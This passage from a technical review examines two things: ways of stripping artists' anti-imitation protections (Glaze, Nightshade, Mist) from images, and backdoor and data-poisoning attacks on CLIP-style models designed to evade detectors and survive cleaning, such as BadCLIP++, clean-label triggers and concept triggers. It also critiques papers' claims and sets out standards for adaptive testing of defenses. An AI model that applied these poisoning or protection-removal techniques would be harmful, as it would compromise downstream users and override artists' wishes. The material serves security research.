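The group's best single method, noisy upscaling, adds random noise to an image and then applies a model built to enlarge and sharpen noisy pictures. Its median success rate was above 40% against each of the three tools. It worked about equally well on historical artists (42.2%) and living ones (43.5%), so the main objection to IMPRESS doesn't apply. A more complex method based on IMPRESS had no significant advantage over noisy upscaling.

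Glaze often failed even when nobody tried to remove it. With an ordinary fine-tuning script, imitations from models trained on protected art won 30% of the comparisons. Hönig and colleagues calculate that the original Glaze results imply a rate of at most 10%. They attribute the gap to small differences, which artists cannot control, between their script and the one Shan's group used.

They also report that choosing the best of four methods for each prompt gave results at least as good as those from unprotected art for most artists. This somewhat overstates how well the methods work, because the same votes were used to choose each winner and to score it. If four methods each had a 40% chance of winning any independent vote, and each received five votes, picking the one with the most wins would raise the average rate to about 62% by luck alone. A real imitator can also try several methods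 and keep the best picture, but has to choose without those votes.

Hönig and colleagues used lay people as judges. Most of the artists they approached were reluctant to join a study that would expose weaknesses in the tools. The researchers argue that lay opinion still matters because lay people are potential customers. That is a fair argument about lost commissions, but it is less convincing on whether an imitation captures a style in detail.

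### The Glaze team's reply

In its reply, the Glaze team confirmed that noisy upscaling had a significant effect on Glaze version 1 and some effect on version 2.0. It argued that the method discards the artist's own pixels along with the perturbation, which does the most harm to faces, textured art and high-contrast art. The team first tested its own version of the attack and, after receiving the original code, acknowledged that the original produced better pictures.

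The Glaze team responded by releasing Glaze 2.1, with what it called short-term adjustments against noisy upscaling. The team showed sample images and said results varied widely between artists, with flat colours and familiar styles such as anime more vulnerable. Carlini, who worked on the attack, said the protection was still inadequate after the update. Neither side has published a viewer study of version 2.1 like the one for version 1.1.1.

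### Networks trained to remove the perturbation

LightShed can go on to subtract the perturbation it has found. If $\hat\delta$ is the network's estimate, the cleaned picture is

$$x_{\text{clean}}=x_{\text{protected}}-\hat\delta$$

Unlike noisy upscaling, this method should leave the rest of the picture unchanged, but any error in the estimate stays in the image. Foerster and colleagues say it works on Glaze and Nightshade, and that a single model can recognize the perturbations of several tools. They give the code only to researchers who request it.

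*GLEAN* (2024) also trains a network to remove perturbations and uses Glaze 2.1, the version made to resist noisy upscaling. It describes the results as promising.

Model trainers may no longer need special tools to remove protections from images. In *Off-The-Shelf Image-to-Image Models Are All You Need...*, Pleimling, Abdullah and colleagues (2026) prompted general image-editing models to clean protected images, without adapting the models to any protection. They tested six kinds of protection, including Mist but not Glaze or Nightshade. More capable models generally removed more of the protection. The strongest model tested was OpenAI's GPT-4o image model from 2025, so current generators can probably do better.

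In one test, Pleimling and colleagues compared this approach with LightShed and noisy upscaling. They protected 100 cat pictures with Mist, cleaned them with each method, and had a model learn the idea of a cat from five pictures at a time. More than 85% of the time, viewers preferred images the model made after learning from unprotected pictures to those it made after learning from pictures cleaned with LightShed. The researchers conclude that LightShed fails to remove Mist.

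LightShed may instead have lost because it damaged the pictures, since Mist's protection seemed to do little visible harm in the same study. Viewers showed no significant preference between images generated after training on unprotected pictures and those generated after training on pictures that still had Mist's protection. This part of the study had only 15 participants.

Viewers judged the results from pictures cleaned with GPT-4o more appropriate than those from unprotected pictures over 80% of the time. Removing the perturbation alone could hardly improve on the original, so GPT-4o was probably redrawing the cats. That works for a trainer who needs a convincing cat, but the test didn't measure whether cleaning preserves an illustrator's line and texture, which someone copying that illustrator would need.

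The group also tried to build protections designed to withstand cleaning. They included the cleaning model in the optimization of a tool that guards face photographs, but the model still defeated the new protection on 83% of the pictures tested. They suggest that broad, gradual changes to an image might survive cleaning better than fine ones.

### A published picture cannot be updated

An artist has to choose a protection before publishing a picture, without knowing which model or removal method someone will later use on it. A trainer can save the picture and wait for a better removal method, which would then work on everything saved in the meantime. The artist can replace the picture with a newly protected version, but cannot recall the copies that others have downloaded or archived.

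A trainer needs only one successful attempt at removing the protection, and can pick the artists whose work is easiest to clean. Hönig and colleagues found that some artists' work was much easier to clean than others'. The tools don't show users how well their own work is protected.

The Glaze developers acknowledge on their website that Glaze is "not a permanent solution" and that a future algorithm could expose art that is protected today. They present it as a way to gain time while courts and legislators act. They also say it does little for styles a base model has already learned, such as impressionism or popular kinds of anime.

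The two groups disagree about whether temporary protection is worth having. Hönig and colleagues warn that artists who trust a weak tool may publish work they would otherwise keep offline. The Glaze team compares its tools to virus scanners and spam filters, which are useful even though attackers keep finding ways around them. The comparison is imperfect because updating a virus scanner protects the whole computer from then on, but updating Glaze can't protect pictures that have already been copied.

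Whether Glaze helps an artist depends partly on what the artist would do without it. In the survey by Shan and colleagues, over 95% of artists posted work online, and 53% of those had already posted less or removed work because of AI imitation, or expected to. An artist who has to advertise online anyway gains from even a modest obstacle to imitators, but one who would otherwise have withdrawn the work could be making a mistake by relying on Glaze. Nobody in this exchange measured how many artists are in each group.

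### Consent and corrupted data

Artists use these tools because developers have taken their work without asking or paying. Respondents to the Glaze survey objected to this more than to the existence of AI art, and one wrote that they would have "no problem" with paid and permitted use. About 97% expected AI imitation to reduce job security for some artists. The survey spread through the networks of artists already active on the issue, so it probably overstates how common these views are, though the complaint about consent doesn't depend on how many artists share it.

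The law gives artists limited help. The LightShed researchers cite legal analysts who point out that copyright protects particular works and not a style. Shan, Wu and their co-authors raise, but don't answer, the question of whether removing Glaze might violate Section 1201 of US copyright law, which forbids bypassing technical measures that control access to a work. Anyone can view a Glaze-protected picture, so it isn't obvious that Glaze controls access.

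For a trainer, a Nightshade image is a poisoned training example whatever the motive behind it. When asked about the two tools, OpenAI said it was working to make its systems more robust against "this type of abuse". Glaze mainly affects people who try to imitate the artist using it, but a successful Nightshade attack on "dog" affects everyone who asks the model for a dog, including people with no part in the dispute. A developer who tries to respect artists' wishes could still collect Nightshade images from third-party sites where nothing shows that the artist objected.

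Shan and colleagues propose Nightshade as a defense against companies whose scrapers ignore requests not to collect a site's content. It is meant to make unlicensed data costly enough that paying for a licence becomes attractive. Reliable detection weakens that incentive, because a company that can find nearly all Nightshade images with one scan has little reason to pay for unprotected ones.

The researchers who break the tools say they want to help artists. Hönig's group and Pleimling's group both reported their findings to the developers of the affected tools. Foerster said in a University of Cambridge statement that "we must let creatives know that they are still at risk".

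None of these studies shows that Glaze or Nightshade has damaged a major commercial image generator. In the closest test, in 2023, Shan and colleagues uploaded Glaze-protected art to scenario.gg, a commercial service that fine-tunes models on its customers' pictures. Artists judged the protection successful about 92% of the time, but the service made no known attempt to remove it. The evidence for Nightshade still comes from models that its developers trained themselves.

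## Attacks designed to defeat the defenses

Publishing a poisoning defense shows attackers what they have to get past. Most defenses rely on at least one of four assumptions: that poisoned captions don't fit their images, that a trigger is not a natural part of the image, that poisoned pairs look different from clean ones in a model's representations, and that further training on clean data makes a model forget a backdoor. Researchers have designed attacks that violate each of these assumptions, though some of these attacks need more poisoned pairs or succeed less often.

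### Captions that fit their images

A clean-label attack on CLIP adds the trigger only to images whose accurate captions already mention the target, so checking for image-caption mismatches does not detect the poisoned images.

The clean-label attack needs more poisoned pairs than an ordinary patch backdoor. For the ordinary backdoor on CC3M, Huang and colleagues used the 0.01% poison rate that Carlini and Terzis had found sufficient, or about 230 pairs. For the clean-label version of the same patch, they used 0.07%, or about 1,600 pairs, after a coarse search for the lowest effective rate.

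The contrastive loss helps explain the difference. Let $s_j$ be the similarity between image $j$ and its caption, and $p_j$ the probability that the model gives that caption within the batch. The image-to-text part of the loss changes with $s_j$ at the rate

$$\frac{\partial(-\log p_j)}{\partial s_j}=-\frac{1-p_j}{\tau}$$

A pair that already matches well therefore has little effect on the weights. In the two-pair batch used earlier to explain the loss, the patched street scene matched its banana caption with probability 0.12, so its pull was 0.88/τ. A patched photo of a real banana that matched its caption with probability 0.88 would pull with only 0.12/τ, about a seventh as much. (The similarity to the sevenfold gap in poison rates is a coincidence, because these probabilities change throughout training.)

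The smaller pull is also less useful to the attacker. The banana in the photo already matches the caption, so the encoder can learn to pair them without relying much on the patch. At test time the patch has to outweigh a dog or a car, but the model saw no examples of that during training. For this reason, the original label-consistent attack on classifiers used images that are hard to classify. Nightshade avoids the problem by changing the features the model extracts from the image.

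Clean-label attacks, which use accurate captions, can still weaken a defense. In Huang's tests, SafeCLIP stopped the ordinary patch attack completely, but the clean-label version still succeeded 19.9% of the time, perhaps because well-matched poisons entered SafeCLIP's safe set. The AUC of Cognitive Distillation, the detector that looks for the smallest decisive part of an image, fell from 97% on the ordinary patch to 49% on the clean-label version. RoCLIP stopped the clean-label attack, as did removing the 10% of pairs with the highest outlier scores.

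### Fluent captions that are still false

*ToxicTextCLIP* assumes an attacker who can publish image-caption pairs but doesn't know the victim's model and can't be sure that the pairs will enter the dataset. Its captions are fluent, with an average perplexity (a measure of how unpredictable a text is to a language model) of 409, compared with 755 for the original web captions. A filter that removed clumsy writing would therefore discard many legitimate captions before it removed these.

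However, the captions in its targeted attack describe something the image doesn't show, so it is not clean-label. Li and colleagues tested CLIP-score filtering and VDC against the attack, and each caught about 94% of the poisons. CLIP-score filtering lowered the attack's success rate by 46 points, but VDC didn't lower it at all. Catching most of the poisons was therefore not enough, and the result may have depended on which ones remained. Chance also affects the results, since the undefended attack succeeded 93% of the time in one of Li's comparisons and 81% in another.

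Cleaning the finished model helped only a little. After CleanCLIP, *ToxicTextCLIP*'s targeted attack still succeeded for 75% of images on CC3M and 83% on YFCC, although each figure comes from only 24 images. Its sentence trigger still made a target image the top result for 87% of queries on CC3M. Even a crude attack that added the trigger to randomly chosen captions reached 64% without a defense. Defenders who look for triggers only in images would miss both versions of the trigger attack.

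### Triggers that belong in the picture

Many defenses look for something the attacker added to an image. *C² Attack* (Hu, Liao and colleagues, 2025) instead uses a concept already in the image as the trigger. In the paper's example, the attacker labels pictures that strongly show water as "boat", and the trained model then calls a duck on a pond a boat. Repainting a suspicious region or reconstructing a small patch is unlikely to help, because the attacker hasn't added a pattern to the image.

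Hu and colleagues assume an attacker with full control of training, who is much more powerful than one who only publishes web pages. They fine-tune a classifier built on CLIP's image encoder, and in their main experiments they poison 1% of the data, a hundred times the rate of the usual patch attack on CLIP.

Li's group later tested it as a data-only attack on CIFAR-10. CLIP scores and VDC missed most of the poisons, even though these were mislabelled and VDC had caught nearly all the mislabelled images in its developers' tests on the same dataset. Perhaps images chosen for a concept related to the target are harder to recognize as mislabelled than randomly chosen ones.

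Defenses that don't depend on an added pattern did much better. CleanCLIP cut the attack's success by 92 percentage points and TraceGuard by 93, while BDetCLIP made no difference. All the published changes in success are multiples of 1/98, which suggests the test used only 98 images. Still, the CleanCLIP result conflicts with Hu's claim that the attack withstands advanced defenses.

However, the attacker can't control when a concept trigger appears. If a model calls every lake a boat, ordinary users will notice. The attacker therefore needs a concept rare enough to go unnoticed in testing but common enough to provide images for the poisoned examples.

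BadCLIP++ uses a trigger that resembles a QR code. People expect these codes on posters and packaging, so a reviewer might not be suspicious. In Liang and colleagues' test with physical objects, this trigger worked 65% of the time, compared with 18% for a BadNets patch and 0% for BadCLIP.

### Poisons that blend in with clean data

Several detectors for supervised classifiers depend on latent separability, the tendency of poisoned examples to form their own group in a model's internal representations. Li and colleagues cite Tan and Shokri (2020) and Qi and colleagues (2023) as evidence that attackers can make poisoned representations resemble clean ones while keeping the backdoor.

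A backdoor in CLIP has to move triggered images towards the target caption, which clean images of the target are already near. BadCLIP++ tries to place triggered images close to those clean ones to make them harder to detect. In Liang's tests, the outlier detector DAO caught 68% of BadCLIP++'s poisoned samples, compared with 78% for BadNets and 94% for Blended. VDC caught 58%, compared with 89% for BadNets. The DAO results don't include a false positive rate, so it's unclear how much clean data DAO would have removed.

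A third filter, PSBD, caught only 0.3% of the BadCLIP++ poisons while flagging 50.4% of the clean pairs. Random flagging at the same rate would have caught about half of the poisons too. The result therefore suggests that poisoned and clean data can be distinguished, although Liang's group takes it as evidence that they can't. PSBD's score separated nearly all of the poisons from half of the clean pairs, but in the wrong direction, so a defender who knew this could have reversed the rule.

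Li's group tested whether a successful attack has to leave some trace. They made weak, medium and strong versions of five attacks, each with the same number of poisons. The BadCLIP versions succeeded 8%, 35% and 70% of the time. As the attacks grew stronger, their poisons moved further from the clean data on TraceGuard's features, while the poisons' CLIP scores mostly stayed within the normal range.

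This supports looking for relationships between pairs, but they can be hard to detect. The best single feature detected only 28% of the strong BadCLIP poisons at a 5% false positive rate. The reworded Text-Guided Backdoor also evaded TraceGuard without becoming weaker on average.

### Backdoors that survive clean training

Liang's group introduced BadCLIP in 2024 and BadCLIP++ in February 2026. BadCLIP optimizes its trigger so that triggered images already resemble the target in CLIP's embedding space. If the target is "banana," fine-tuning on clean data preserves what the model has learned about real bananas and may preserve the backdoor too. In the group's tests, BadCLIP still succeeded 89.6% of the time after the CleanCLIP defense, compared with 17.1% for the BadNets patch.

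BadCLIP and BadCLIP++ also survived when Liang's group trained a new linear classifier on the encoder's ImageNet embeddings. They succeeded 76% and 87% of the time, respectively, while the other eleven attacks all fell below 2%. Bansal's patch backdoor had succeeded 90% of the time in a similar test, but that model had learned the backdoor while training from scratch, whereas Liang's group added the backdoors by fine-tuning OpenAI's released model.

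BadCLIP++ also changes the training loss to make the backdoor persist, and Liang and colleagues offer a mathematical argument for why this works. Let $g_{\text{ft}}$ be the gradient of the clean fine-tuning loss and $g_{\text{bd}}$ the gradient of the backdoor loss, which is lower when the backdoor is stronger. If $\theta$ is the angle between them, one fine-tuning step of size $\eta$ changes the backdoor loss by at most

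$$\Delta L_{\text{bd}}\le-\eta\,\|g_{\text{bd}}\|\,\|g_{\text{ft}}\|\cos\theta+\tfrac12\,\kappa\,\eta^2\,\|g_{\text{ft}}\|^2$$

The constant $\kappa$ measures how sharply the loss surface curves. Suppose both gradients have length 1, $\cos\theta$ is 0.2 and $\kappa$ is 2. With a step of 0.1, the bound is −0.01, so clean training strengthens the backdoor. With a step of 0.5, the bound is +0.15, so the model could forget the backdoor.

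The argument therefore applies only to small steps near the poisoned weights, and only if the two gradients don't oppose each other. It explains why gentle fine-tuning can fail but gives little insight into PAR, which starts with a high learning rate and pushes the embeddings far from their old positions. Liang's tests of nineteen defenses did not include PAR.

### The claim about nineteen defenses

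BadCLIP++ reports in its abstract that the attack's success rate stays above 99.90% under nineteen defenses, with a loss of clean accuracy below 0.8%. The attack poisoned 1,500 of 500,000 pairs (0.3%). The results in the table are much more mixed. The second column shows which attacker fits each test. A defender who cleans or checks a downloaded model gets whatever the attacker trained, but one who filters data or changes the training loss must be running the training.

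| Defenses | Attacker | Result for BadCLIP++ |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning, CleanCLIP, CleanerCLIP, TSC | Training-control | Success of 99.99%, 99.98%, 96.3% and 99.99% |
| DECREE, MM-BD, SEER (checkpoint tests) | Training-control | 10%, 30% and 20% of backdoored models detected |
| STRIP, SCALE-UP, TeCo, BDetCLIP, DeDe (input screens) | Training-control | Detection close to guessing |
| DAO, VDC, PSBD (data filters) | Data-only | 68%, 58% and 0.3% of poisons caught |
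| ABL, UBT, RoCLIP, SafeCLIP (training methods) | Data-only | Success of 99.9%, 98.7%, 97.1% and 0.4% |

Only eight of the nineteen defenses have an attack success rate here, and only four of those rates exceed 99.90%. SafeCLIP stopped the attack. The 0.8-point loss of accuracy is the difference between two undefended models, a clean one at 59.7% and a backdoored one at 58.9%. After CleanerCLIP, the gap was 2.8 points.

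Liang's group dismisses SafeCLIP as impractical because the defended model's accuracy was only 15%, but that may reflect how the group trained its models more than the effect of the defense. A clean model trained with SafeCLIP reached just 21% in the same test, and both figures are close to the 18% that SafeCLIP's developers reported for training from scratch on CC3M.

Without the two loss terms that protect the model's weights, BadCLIP++ succeeded 98.9% of the time before cleaning, 93.4% after ordinary fine-tuning and 81.1% after CleanCLIP. Of the cleaning tests, this one is the closest to a data-only attack. With both terms, which require control over training, the attack succeeded 99.98% of the time after CleanCLIP. Training control therefore added about 19 points, but the attack was hard to remove even without it.

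Li's data-only tests support this last point. CleanCLIP cut the success of BadCLIP++ by only 4 points, from roughly 90%. But RoCLIP cut it by 85 points and BDetCLIP by 83, whereas Liang's group had found RoCLIP almost useless and BDetCLIP close to guessing. TraceGuard also worked well, except when Li's group resampled the data at low poison rates. Li's models reached about 98% clean accuracy, so the test must have been much easier than classifying all 1,000 ImageNet categories.

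The claim that BadCLIP++ defeats nineteen defenses is therefore wrong, but the attack is a serious problem for anyone who downloads a checkpoint and relies on CleanCLIP. Trainers who control the data and the training loss can use better defenses.

### What a sound adaptive test requires

Running one strong attack against many defenses shows how far that attack transfers, but it doesn't test them against an adaptive attacker, who knows how a defense works and optimizes against it. *ToxicTextCLIP*, for example, used the same kind of poison against RoCLIP, SafeCLIP and CleanCLIP without tuning it to any of them. Even a simple change to an attack can matter. When Singh and colleagues replaced noise triggers with regular patterns, CleanCLIP became much less effective.

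The attacker's powers also have to match the setting in which the defense is used. The attacker should control only the data when the defense is a filter for web data, but should also control the training loss when the defense is a method for cleaning downloaded models.

Detection rates alone can mislead. TraceGuard caught most of *ToxicTextCLIP*'s poisons without stopping the attack, and it missed nearly all the poisons in a version of BadCLIP++ that hardly worked anyway. A sound test therefore completes training and measures the adapted attack's success with and without the defense, as well as clean accuracy.

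The attacker also needs enough computing power. GARD's developers, for example, simulated only a tiny part of the cleaning run at a time. The attacker needs several attempts too, because results can vary widely. Without a defense, one adapted version of the Text-Guided Backdoor succeeded 34% of the time on average over three runs, with a standard deviation of 19 percentage points.

Evaluators should also tune the defense carefully, without using knowledge of which examples are poisoned. Otherwise, a poor result may reflect the settings more than the method. CleanerCLIP cut BadCLIP's success rate from 98.8% to 1.6% in Liang's tests, but by only 1.2 percentage points in Li's.

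By these standards, the evidence is uneven:

| Defense family | Method | Tailored attack? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Download checks | Perceptual hashes | No | Evasion seems likely from attacks on such hashes elsewhere |
| Data filters | CLIP score | No, only attacks with plausible captions | Caught 26% of BadCLIP++ poisons in Li's test |
| Data filters | TraceGuard | Yes | Failed against the Text-Guided Backdoor |
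| Outlier detection | DAO | No, only attacks meant to blend in | Caught 68% of BadCLIP++ poisons |
| Robust pretraining | RoCLIP, SafeCLIP | Partly, without optimized poisons | Both held |
| Robust pretraining | OTCCLIP | Yes | Held on two small curated datasets |
| Model cleaning | CleanCLIP | Yes, triggers unlike its augmentations | Attacks succeeded up to 91% of the time |
| Model cleaning | GARD | Yes, with a limited simulation | Attacks fell below 1% |
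| Checkpoint tests | DECREE | Yes | Later attacks evaded it and succeeded over 99% of the time |
| Checkpoint tests | AMDET | Partly, without disguising the loss curvature | Detected about 97% |
| Checkpoint tests | CLIP-Inspector | Yes | Detected seven or eight of ten weakened backdoors |
| Input screens | BDetCLIP | No, only general attacks | Conflicting results for BadCLIP++ |
| Diffusion-model detectors | DAA, TNC-Detect | Yes | Evasion weakened the attack or damaged the images |

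In most of these tailored tests, the developers of a defense attacked their own method, which may not be enough. For example, DECREE's developers could evade it only by weakening their attack, but Liu and Zhang later evaded it with almost no loss of attack strength.
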